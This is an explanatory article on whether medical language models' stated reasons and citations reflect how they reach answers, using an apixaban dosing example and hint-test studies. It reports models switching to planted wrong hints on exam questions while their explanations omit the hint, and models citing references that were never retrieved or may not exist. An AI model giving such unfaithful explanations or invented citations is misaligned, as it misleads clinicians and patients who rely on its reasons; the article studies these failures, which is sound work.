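# Faithfulness of language-model explanations and retrieval-augmented generation in clinical settings

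## How medical language models answer, explain and cite

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Doctors, nurses and patients now ask these programs medical questions in very large numbers. The model usually gives reasons for its answer, and in many products it also lists sources. People use those reasons and sources to decide whether to trust the answer. Whether they should depends partly on faithfulness, which roughly means that the stated reasons and sources are the ones that actually produced the answer. A reply can be correct, well argued and properly referenced without being faithful.

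### A dosing question

Apixaban, sold as Eliquis, is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. Doctors prescribe it to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to a stroke. Most of these patients take 5 mg twice a day. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drug labels in the United States, allows for an exception. According to the FDA's *ELIQUIS (apixaban) tablets, for oral use*, the recommended dose is 2.5 mg twice a day for patients with at least two of these characteristics:

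- age 80 or over
- body weight of 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more

That text dates from April 2025. Cardinal Health's *ELIQUIS (apixaban) tablets, for oral use* (2026), a distributor's version of the label effective April 2026, has the same rule.

Take a woman of 83 with atrial fibrillation who weighs 57 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL. Her doctor asks a model for the dose. The reply might look like this (an invented illustration, not the output of any product):

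> She should take apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily. She is over 80 and weighs less than 60 kg, which meets two of the three criteria for the lower dose. Her creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL is below the threshold. Source: Eliquis prescribing information, section 2.1.

Every statement in it is correct, and the source is the right one, but the text doesn't show how the model arrived at 2.5 mg. The model may have applied the rule from the label it cites, or it may have already learned the rule in training and added the label afterwards. It may also have learned that frail old people tend to get the smaller tablet, and written out the rule only because such answers normally include it, without counting the criteria. In that case, it would probably also give 2.5 mg to an 83-year-old with the same creatinine who weighs 75 kg, although that patient meets only one criterion and should get 5 mg.

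### Where the words come from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses its entire input (the question, the developer's instructions and any documents) to calculate how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The calculation uses billions of numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters, mostly by having the model predict the next token throughout a very large collection of text.

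A model's parametric memory is what it learned in training and can state without consulting a document. The apixaban rule is very likely in the parametric memory of any large model, since the label and many articles about it are on the open web. This memory has drawbacks for medical use. It stops at the date of training, and *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs. It also comes without references, because the parameters hold no record of which document each fact came from.

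The model produces its reasons by the same loop as its answer. If the reply opens with "2.5 mg", the model then writes its reasons as a continuation of text that already contains the dose. Developers can instead have the model write out its working first, which is called a chain of thought. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of thought as a sequence of intermediate steps that lead to the response. One has to test whether the steps actually lead to it.

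Many leading models now write a long chain of thought before they answer, but the companies that sell them often hide it and show only a summary, which is also written by a model. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, its reasons for hiding the chain of thought included user experience and competitive advantage, the latter presumably because rivals can train their own models on such text. OpenAI also wanted to leave the raw reasoning unpolished so that its staff could monitor it, which makes it awkward to show to customers. A clinician who opens a product's "reasoning" panel may therefore be reading a summary, which may omit some steps.

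### Adding documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy for a model's stored knowledge being out of date and lacking references. The system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. Kim and colleagues built a typical medical RAG system to find out where it goes wrong.

Before anyone asks a question, the developer collects documents, such as journal articles, guidelines, drug labels or a hospital's own protocols, and software splits them into passages, often of a few hundred words. Where the splits fall can matter a good deal. The apixaban label recommends the lower dose for patients with at least two of three characteristics, then lists the characteristics. If a split separates the rule from the list, the first passage lacks the criteria, and the second doesn't say that a patient must meet at least two of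 them.

When a question arrives, the system searches the passages. Some systems look for passages that share words with the question. Others convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then look for the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Kim and colleagues used MedCPT, a search model for biomedical text. A system may also have a language model rewrite the question first, because a doctor's wording is not always a good search query.

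The system then ranks the candidates, sometimes with the help of a slower model that reads the question and each passage together, and keeps the top few. Kim and colleagues kept sixteen. Medical experts found that only 21.8% of the passages contained anything an adequate answer needed. For 31% of the 200 test questions, none of the sixteen was relevant. Keeping more passages improved coverage only slowly and let in more irrelevant text. These poor results come from a single set-up that the researchers assembled from commonly used parts, and a commercial product with a better search engine may well do better.

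Software then pastes the chosen passages into the model's input, usually with a number or title on each, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model writes its answer token by token, as it would without the passages, and can still draw on its parametric memory. If the apixaban label is in its input, the model can take the rule from the label or from that memory, and the answer can look the same either way.

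### Attaching the citations

Products can attach citations in quite different ways, and the difference matters for faithfulness.

Some systems finish the answer first, then run a separate search for documents that match its statements. The model may have answered from parametric memory alone or after reading retrieved passages, but the later search runs independently of anything it read. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, since they carry no information about how the model reached its answer. Readers can still use them to check a claim, but a search for text that matches "apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" could easily land on the wrong paragraph of the right document. The same section of the label lists that dose for patients who have just had a hip or knee replaced, and for those who have completed at least six months of treatment for a blood clot.

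In other systems the model writes the citations as part of the answer, putting a passage's number after the statement that the passage is meant to support. It generates these numbers token by token, like the rest of the answer. A citation may reflect what the model drew on, but Wallat and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees this. For example, a model can cite the drug label for a dose that came from its training data rather than from the label.

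A model can also cite something that was never in its input. Kim and colleagues compared every reference in their models' answers with the retrieved passages. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 11.1% of references matched no retrieved passage; for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, the share was 34.5%. The researchers checked some of these unmatched references by hand and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of those from GPT-4o and 77.2% of those from Llama. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones probably invent fewer references, although the same mechanism still allows them to do so.

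### Who uses these tools

OpenEvidence is probably the best-known specialised tool for clinicians in the United States. It answers medical questions in prose, with references. A competitor, UpToDate Expert AI, comes from Wolters Kluwer, publisher of the long-established reference work UpToDate. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) write that both tools rely heavily on RAG, but acknowledge not knowing the underlying architecture of either. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure which method each product uses to attach citations.

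Many of the usage figures come from the companies themselves. OpenEvidence claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use its tool, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026). Vishwanath and colleagues repeat a Wolters Kluwer estimate that clinicians at 70% of major enterprise health systems use UpToDate Expert AI. The 70% is a share of health systems, not of clinicians, so a system where only a handful of doctors have tried the tool would presumably count.

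In October 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published a study with better data on how clinicians use OpenEvidence. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. These include nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so the figure does not confirm or refute the company's claim about physicians. About half of all questions (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, especially treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The study is not fully independent either, since three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, as Nonalgorithmic's essay *When the answer will be there* (2026) points out. The essay also notes that clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. Such questions made up 35% of questions in the specialty where they were rarest and 88% in emergency medicine,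 where they were most common. Someone asking about an unfamiliar field is less likely to notice a wrong answer unaided and has more need of the reasons and sources.

Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston-area research centre, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. But UW School of Pharmacy reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found mistakes in OpenEvidence's dosing recommendations for a heart medication, and that the tool answered a question on managing miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply.

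It is harder to say how much of daily practice this accounts for. In a survey of hospital physicians at one academic centre, Bagla (2026) found that two-thirds had taken up AI without institutional oversight, and that they preferred a platform made for medicine. Most of them used AI in fewer than a quarter of their clinical encounters.

Patients mostly use general chatbots. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, based on the company's own survey, reports that clinicians tend to rely on healthcare-specific tools, while patients ask ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, found that roughly a third of US adults turn to chatbots for health advice and that 19% use them to interpret test results. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* cites that poll and OpenAI's own figure that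 more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health.

A public dispute arose in 2026 over whether specialised tools or general models give better answers. In June, researchers at NYU Langone published a comparison in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on two standard benchmarks and on 100 real clinical questions, with physicians grading the answers blind. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and contaminated test questions, but the researchers stood by their work. A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead, though Spichak notes that the company had helped to develop the data collection and had paid the physicians who did the grading. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company has since introduced three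 new models, in September. Both studies compared the quality of the answers, and neither tested whether the reasons and citations reflected how the models produced those answers.

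## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's answer. This definition comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper that much later research builds on. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. To show the harm in confusing the two, they imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here because of the legal consequences. A doctor reading the apixaban answer could similarly assume that its explanation shows how the model reached it.

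Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Someone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Even expert cardiologists who rate the reasoning in the apixaban answer are therefore measuring its plausibility.

Correctness is not a reliable sign of faithfulness either, because an explanation can accurately report mistaken reasoning. Suppose a model uses a weight limit of 50 kg instead of 60 kg, and recommends 5 mg for the 83-year-old woman of 57 kg because she meets only the age criterion. An explanation that gives this reasoning is faithful even though the dose is wrong. It is also useful, because a doctor who knows the drug's label will spot the wrong limit.

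The original answer recommended 2.5 mg, gave the patient's age and weight as the two criteria she met, and cited section 2.1 of the label. A reader with the sources can check the first four rows of this table, but not the last two.

| Property | What it requires | The apixaban answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The answer is right | Yes: 2.5 mg twice daily is the label dose for this patient |
| Plausibility | Readers find the explanation convincing | Probably: it applies the criteria a doctor would expect |
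| Groundedness | The retrieved text supports the claims in the answer | Yes, if the system retrieved the dosing section |
| Citation correctness | The cited passage supports the statement it is attached to | Yes: section 2.1 contains the rule |
| Citation faithfulness | The cited passage supports the statement and also influenced the model in producing it | Unknown: the rule may have come from parametric memory |
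| Explanation faithfulness | The stated reasons reflect what actually produced the answer | Unknown: the model may have gone by general frailty |

An answer can easily have some of these properties but not others. If a hospital's document collection still holds an old protocol with the wrong creatinine limit, an answer can be grounded in that protocol and still be inaccurate. If the rule is in the third retrieved passage but the model cites the seventh, the answer is grounded but the citation is incorrect.

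Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A model can therefore give a faithful explanation with an unfaithful citation. For example, it might apply the two-of-three rule as it describes, but from parametric memory, and cite the label afterwards. A model could also give an unfaithful explanation with a faithful citation. It might copy "2.5 mg" from the retrieved label because the passage mentions old age and low weight, without counting the criteria, and then write out a count.

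### A study that uses the word differently

Wallat and colleagues point out that earlier RAG papers used "faithfulness" for what is really citation correctness. Medical studies have stretched the word further. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions, most of them the kind that patients ask after surgery. On a five-point "faithfulness" scale, the unmodified model averaged 3.7, a version with extra training on postoperative questions and answers (fine-tuning) averaged 4.4, a version with RAG averaged 4.5, and one that combined fine-tuning with RAG averaged 4.6.

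An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, compared each answer with a reference answer that the researchers had prepared from the same materials that went into the RAG system's document collection. The score therefore reflects agreement with those materials, wherever the model's answer came from, and its rise from 3.7 to 4.5 doesn't show that RAG makes a model answer from its sources. The fine-tuned model answered without any documents, and its score did not differ significantly from RAG's. A measure of where answers come from should separate those two versions sharply. A clinician who applied the same scale gave similar scores, which is reassuring about the judge but doesn't change what the scale measures.

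Even as a measure of agreement, the baseline's 3.7 is hard to interpret. Thirty of the 150 questions had nothing to do with postoperative care. Prabha and colleagues gave instructions for declining such questions to every version except the baseline, which declined none of them. If the judge gave all thirty answers the lowest score, the baseline's other 120 answers would average about 4.4, close to the scores of the other versions. The researchers think the differences in instructions likely explain the gap in scores.

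### Why faithfulness is a matter of degree

Any explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly all of a calculation that involves billions of parameters. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that explanations will always diverge from the model's actual reasoning on some inputs, so anyone who wants to prove an explanation method unfaithful can find a counterexample. They therefore consider a yes-or-no standard unproductive and want researchers to measure instead how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs.

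For apixaban, the explanation "two of the three criteria" might describe a model's behaviour almost perfectly when creatinine is in mg/dL, the unit on the US label. The same model might go wrong when a laboratory reports creatinine in micromoles per litre, where the limit is about 133 instead of 1.5. Only hospitals that use the American unit could then rely on the explanation.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found this sort of unevenness in practice. They had several models classify texts, including film reviews as positive or negative, and explain their classifications in different ways. On the film reviews, Llama 2's explanations were most faithful when it edited the review to reverse its own classification, while Mistral's were most faithful when it listed the words that mattered. The models date from 2023, so these rankings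 are of little use now. But faithfulness also varied more generally with the model, the task and the kind of explanation, which is a good reason to distrust any single faithfulness score for a medical product.

### Two ways to make it testable

People have no readable record of a model's "true reasoning" to compare an explanation with, so researchers usually restate the definition of faithfulness as a claim about the model's behaviour.

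The causal reading requires the stated reasons to cause the answer, so changing one of them should change the answer in the way the explanation implies. Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring model that rejects an applicant with a biology degree. They ask the model for the smallest edit to the résumé that would reverse the decision, and it replaces the degree with one in computer science. They then submit the edited résumé in a new session so that the earlier conversation can't influence the result. If the model now recommends the applicant, the explanation passes the test.

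The same kind of test applies to the apixaban explanation. The explanation implies that raising the patient's weight from 57 to 75 kg should change the dose to 5 mg, and that raising only her creatinine, from 1.1 to 1.3 mg/dL, should leave the dose unchanged. The test needs care when a patient meets more criteria than the dose reduction requires, which is a form of overdetermination. If her creatinine were 1.6, she would meet all three criteria, and removing any one would still leave the two she needs. A tester who changed one fact at a time might wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

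On the predictive reading, a faithful explanation helps a reader foresee what the model will do in other cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in two phases. A predictor, which can be a person or another model, sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed one. The predictor then guesses again with the explanation added. If *x* is the original case, *y* the answer, *e* the explanation and *x′* the changed case, the value of the explanation is:

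gain = accuracy when the predictor sees (*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*) − accuracy when the predictor sees (*x*, *y*, *x′*)

Suppose a pharmacist predicts the dose a model will recommend in 100 patient cases with altered details, and gets 70 right without the model's explanations and 85 with them, a gain of 15 percentage points. Without the 70% baseline, the 85% could simply mean that the model is easy to predict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures faithfulness by this kind of gain and reports that explanations from leading models help predict their behaviour across seven domains. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats such prediction as a special case of faithfulness, limited to what people or LLM judges can work out from an explanation.

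The two readings usually agree, but not always. A pharmacist who knows the label by heart may predict the model's answers perfectly without any explanation, so the gain from an explanation is zero even if the stated reasons did cause the answer. A reason can also predict the answer without causing it. For example, a model might mention frailty mostly in cases where it has relied on low weight. A reader who notices this will predict its doses better even though frailty did not affect them.

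A deeper disagreement concerns models that behave identically. One model might count the criteria, while another has memorised the right dose for every combination of age, weight and creatinine. The explanation "She meets two of the three criteria" predicts both models' answers equally well, but describes how only the first one works. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many existing tests assume that two models reason in the same way if and only if they make the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg do not defend this assumption. The difference may not matter much to a doctor who wants to know what a tool will do with the next patient, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how the tool will behave on untested cases.

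An explanation can help doctors make better decisions without being faithful in either sense. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights bear no relation to how the system reached its answers.

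### Hard cases

Suppose the model recommends 2.5 mg and gives the patient's age as its only reason. The dose is right, but the reason is medically wrong, since age alone does not qualify anyone for the lower dose. If the model went by age alone, the explanation is faithful, and the doctor can tell from it that the model would give too little of the drug to an 83-year-old who weighs 75 kg. If the model used both age and weight, the explanation is unfaithful, and the doctor would wrongly expect that error.

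A true explanation can also leave something out. Bruising mentioned in the doctor's question might push the model towards the lower dose without appearing in the explanation. The omission changes nothing for the 57 kg woman, because she meets the criteria for that dose anyway. But for a heavier woman with bruises, the model might give 2.5 mg where the stated rule implies 5 mg. Every explanation omits something, so an omission matters when the missing influence would change the answer in cases the reader cares about. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on invented patients. In borderline cases, adding a remark such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. If a reply shifted by such a remark discussed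 only the symptoms, its explanation would leave out the influence that changed its recommendation.

Explanations written after the answer can be accurate, but they are not a reliable guide to how the model works. A model might work out 2.5 mg from age and weight before it writes anything, then add the criteria. The text came too late to cause the answer, but the reasons it states did cause it, so the explanation is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. If the model would have written the same sentence after basing the dose on frailty, however, the explanation is true only by luck and does not show which reasons the model used. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites an extreme version of this failure, in which some explanation methods give the same output even after researchers replace the model's parameters with random numbers, and so explain nothing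 about the model.

One case in the ChatGPT Health evaluation is harder to classify. A 36-year-old man with asthma has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, and his blood carbon dioxide is slightly high. The physicians who designed the test considered this an emergency, but in 13 of 16 runs the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its explanation described the carbon dioxide result as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then played it down on the grounds that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and that he could still speak in full sentences. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, Ramaswamy describes this as recognising the warning signs and still advising the patient to wait.

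An explanation that names a danger but gives a reason to discount it is faithful if that reason produced the advice. The fault then lies in the clinical judgement. There is limited evidence that the measurements had little effect on the advice. In a version of the case with symptoms only, the tool gave the same advice in 15 of 16 runs, and adding the carbon dioxide result and the other measurements changed that count by only two. This doesn't show whether the man's ability to speak in full sentences was the deciding factor. Testing that would require rerunning the case with a man who cannot finish a sentence.

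The answer format could also have played a part, because the test required one of four lettered options. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave five general models an asthma case of their own. Three of the models chose the emergency department in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, and in every run when they could answer freely. On the original emergency cases, the effect reversed, and free-text answers were more often scored as not urgent enough. The format therefore matters, though not in a consistent direction, and an explanation that lists only clinical findings leaves it out. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) found that internal signals for medical content in smaller models were active while the model processed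 the case but inactive when it picked a letter. This is one way a recommendation can diverge from the reason given for it. Neither study tested ChatGPT Health itself. The clinician who audited the replication also disagreed that the asthma case was clearly an emergency, so the advice may not have been a mistake.

### When one model explains another

The models discussed so far explain their own answers, but in some clinical systems a language model puts into words the output of a separate program that predicts risk. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for diabetes. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicts whether a patient has the disease from eight measurements such as glucose and body mass index. A method called LIME then estimates how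 much each measurement contributed to the prediction by making small changes to the patient's data and fitting a simple formula to the random forest's responses. A language model with access to medical documents turns these estimates into prose.

For that prose to be faithful, LIME has to accurately describe how the random forest reached its prediction, and the language model has to accurately describe LIME's output. Each step can fail. Mannocci and colleagues acknowledge that LIME is unstable because it changes the inputs at random. They also instruct the language model to draw on relevant medical background knowledge, so its explanation could include sensible reasons for suspecting diabetes that the random forest never used.

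The system also has a second kind of explanation, which is even less closely tied to the prediction. The language model makes its own diagnosis from the patient's data, without seeing the random forest's prediction, and explains that diagnosis. The system shows this explanation only when the two diagnoses match, which happened in 82% of test cases. This filter removes open contradictions, but two models can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons. In the example that Mannocci and colleagues give, LIME gives the most weight to glucose, with smaller contributions from body mass index and age, while the language model bases its diagnosis on glucose alone. The explanation might be faithful to the language model and still misdescribe how the random forest made its prediction.

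Agreement also does not mean that the diagnosis is right. The random forest was correct in 75% of cases and the language model in 71%, and the two agreed in 82%. These figures imply that both were wrong in about 18% of all cases, so roughly one in five of the explanations that passed the filter would have supported a wrong diagnosis.

### Doctors misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often do not know what caused their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the one they thought best. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation come up with a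 plausible theory of why someone would choose that way, rather than observing the cause of their choice.

A doctor might likewise prescribe 2.5 mg of apixaban because the patient looks frail, but sincerely cite the dosing criteria as the reason. It can then seem unfair to expect faithful explanations from software but not from medical staff.

This is a good objection to requiring that a model's explanations be perfectly faithful before anyone uses it, since no doctor would meet that standard. It does not show that models explain themselves as well as doctors do. That would take a comparison on the same cases, not a study of shoppers. Hospitals also use training, licensing and audit, so they don't rely only on doctors' accounts of themselves, and a doctor who keeps getting doses wrong will eventually have to answer for it. Colleagues have a fair idea of how people make mistakes when they are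 tired or rushed, but much less idea of how a language model does. If a popular tool bases its answer on frailty when it should count criteria, it may repeat that error for every doctor who asks.

Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by comparing the reasons people gave with what their choices actually depended on. The same approach is far easier with a language model. Anyone with access to a model can ask it the apixaban question a thousand times in an afternoon, with a different body weight each time and no memory of the earlier attempts, which would be impossible with a doctor.

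## Influences the explanation leaves out: tests with hints

In a hint test, researchers ask a question with an added cue that points to a particular answer, then check whether the model follows the cue and whether its explanation mentions it. Because the researchers added the cue, they know one possible cause of the answer without looking inside the model.

For apixaban, the test might run as follows:

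1. Describe the 83-year-old woman who weighs 57 kg, ask the model to choose between 2.5 mg and 5 mg, and record the answer. Suppose it chooses 2.5 mg.
2. In a new session, ask again with a hint towards the other dose, such as "I think it should be 5 mg".
3. Do the same for many other patients, and keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted dose.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

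If the model switches its answer in 40 of 100 cases and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, its mention rate is 25%. The other 60 cases are excluded because a faithful explanation need not mention a hint that made no difference. Models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, so a few of the switches will be due to chance, and careful studies correct for this.

A high mention rate is good news only about that kind of hint. The rest of the explanation could still be wrong.

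In 2023 Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem when they found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion changed models' answers on hard reasoning tasks without appearing in the chains of thought. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39% of the time.

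*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. Mention rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the two figures from 2025 were not typical of all models. A keyword search also found mentions in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it. A simpler explanation is that the final answers are shorter. Either way, a clinician who sees only the final answer will miss most of the mentions.

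The measured rates also depend on how mentions are counted. In a separate paper, Young (2026) applied three ways of detecting a mention to the same 10,276 chains of thought and got rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Small differences between the rates reported in different studies therefore mean little.

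### Wrong hints on medical exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models, since superseded, on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models answered each question without a hint, with a hint that gave the right letter, such as "Hint: the correct answer is A", and with a hint that gave a wrong letter. They had to explain their reasoning in two to four sentences before choosing an answer.

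| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Answer matched the wrong hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Explanation mentioned the correct hint | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. With only 100 questions, most of these figures could be off by eight or nine points, which is small compared with the drop. A patient who read one of these replies from ChatGPT-5 or Gemini would have seen a short medical argument for a wrong answer, with no sign of where the answer came from.

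Claude's 51% is the share of all 100 replies to wrong hints that mentioned the hint, including replies where it didn't switch answers. It chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. In about ten of the 51 replies that mentioned the hint, it chose a different answer.

With correct hints, Claude changed 11 of its answers and mentioned the hint in none of its replies. Most of these omissions are harmless, because Claude already had the right answer to the other 89 questions. The 11 changed answers are more worrying, because a doctor would be satisfied with them and have no reason to suspect that they depended on the hint.

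Afolabi and colleagues' method of detecting mentions probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. Their software looked for set phrases containing the word "hint", so it would have missed "the question gives the answer as B". A manual check of some replies agreed with the software, but the researchers still treat their figures as lower bounds. The explanations were also short, and the test did not cover any hidden chain of thought. Young found a gap between reasoning and final answers, so the hidden text may well have mentioned the hints more often.

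Obedience is a fair defence of the models' answers, but a model that defers to the user can still say in its explanation that it did so. A line that begins "Hint: the correct answer is" looks like information from whoever set the question, and developers train these models to use what users tell them. Afolabi and colleagues concede that compliance may be unsurprising.

A second experiment used a subtler cue. Before each question, the researchers showed the models three solved examples in which the correct option was always B. When the right answer to the new question was not B, the models still chose B in only 1 to 2% of cases, and their accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary examples. No explanation mentioned the position of the answers, but none needed to, because position had almost no effect. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models were susceptible to this sort of pattern.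 Newer models may be less susceptible, or the exam questions may have been too easy for the pattern to matter.

### More hints, and X-rays

*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger medical test, with 1,804 multiple-choice questions, of which 500 come from an existing public collection. A language model wrote the rest from Chinese medical textbooks and licensing exams, and medical annotators checked them. The questions cover six specialties and include diagnosis, dose calculations and general medical reasoning.

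Ji and colleagues wrote seven kinds of hint, including an appeal to clinical guidelines, a suggestion from the user, a highlighted option and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. Each kind had two versions that favoured different options. Including the question without a hint, every item had 15 versions, which gave about 27,000 inputs for each of seven models. An LLM judge decided whether each chain of thought mentioned the hint, and people checked some of its decisions.

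QwQ-32B, an open-weight model trained to reason at length, mentioned the hint in up to 84% of the cases where it followed one. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in only 20 to 30%, although it was the most accurate of the seven models without hints, at 82.8% against 78.2% for QwQ-32B. A hospital choosing between these two on accuracy alone would have picked the one that less often mentioned the hints it followed. HuatuoGPT-o1 did poorly on a combined measure of mentioning hints and resisting them, despite being a specialised medical model. Ji and colleagues left OpenAI's o4-mini out of the mention rates because it often withheld its reasoning.

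Results varied greatly with the kind of hint. Average mention rates were below 10% for hints built into the structure of the question and for references to the model's earlier answer. References to the earlier answer rarely changed the final answer, so their mention rate rests on relatively few cases. Appeals to guidelines harmed both the answers and the reasoning least.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rankings are out of date. Ji and colleagues also seem to have plotted a different measure of faithfulness from the formula they print. The printed formula divides by all hinted questions, so a model that never followed a hint would score zero. QwQ could not reach 84% on that formula while resisting hints better than average, so the published figures are presumably shares of the switched answers, as in the usual hint test.

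*Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* extended the approach to models that answer questions about chest X-rays. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) altered the text or the image and scored six models' explanations for causal attribution, clinical fidelity and confidence calibration. Commercial models scored 25.0% on attribution and open-source models 1.4%, although some of the open-source models were just as accurate. The clinical fidelity scores were much closer, at 36.1% for commercial models and 31.7% for open-source ones.

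Moll and colleagues compared their scoring with the judgement of four radiologists. Agreement in ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was 0.67 for attribution, 0.39 for fidelity and 0.09 for confidence, so only the attribution scores deserve much weight. Changes to the text shifted the explanations more than changes to the image did, which is a concern for a tool meant to interpret images. The researchers also found that a model could mention a planted cue and still give an explanation poorly grounded in the case.

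### Does a missing mention make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have read too much into such results. Any readable explanation has to leave out most of the model's computation, so an explanation that omits the hint may misdescribe the reasoning, or it may be accurate but incomplete. The hint test counts both cases as unfaithful, but a missing mention alone does not prove unfaithfulness.

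This argument is logically hard to fault, but it takes experiments to find out how much of the measured unfaithfulness is really incompleteness. Zaman and Srivastava ran most of theirs on three small models, with questions on science and general knowledge. At least 80% of the explanations for switched answers failed the ordinary hint test. Many of these explanations passed other tests, which check whether the answer changes when researchers remove the chain of thought or make the model unlearn a step in it.

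They then asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They drew 128 replies to each question and kept the *n* replies that switched to the hinted answer, of which *c* mentioned the hint. The probability that at least one of *k* replies picked from these mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*, and the researchers average the result over all questions. When the hint was a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, Google's Gemma 3 reached almost 90% with 16 replies, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra replies made little difference when the hint was an answer hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

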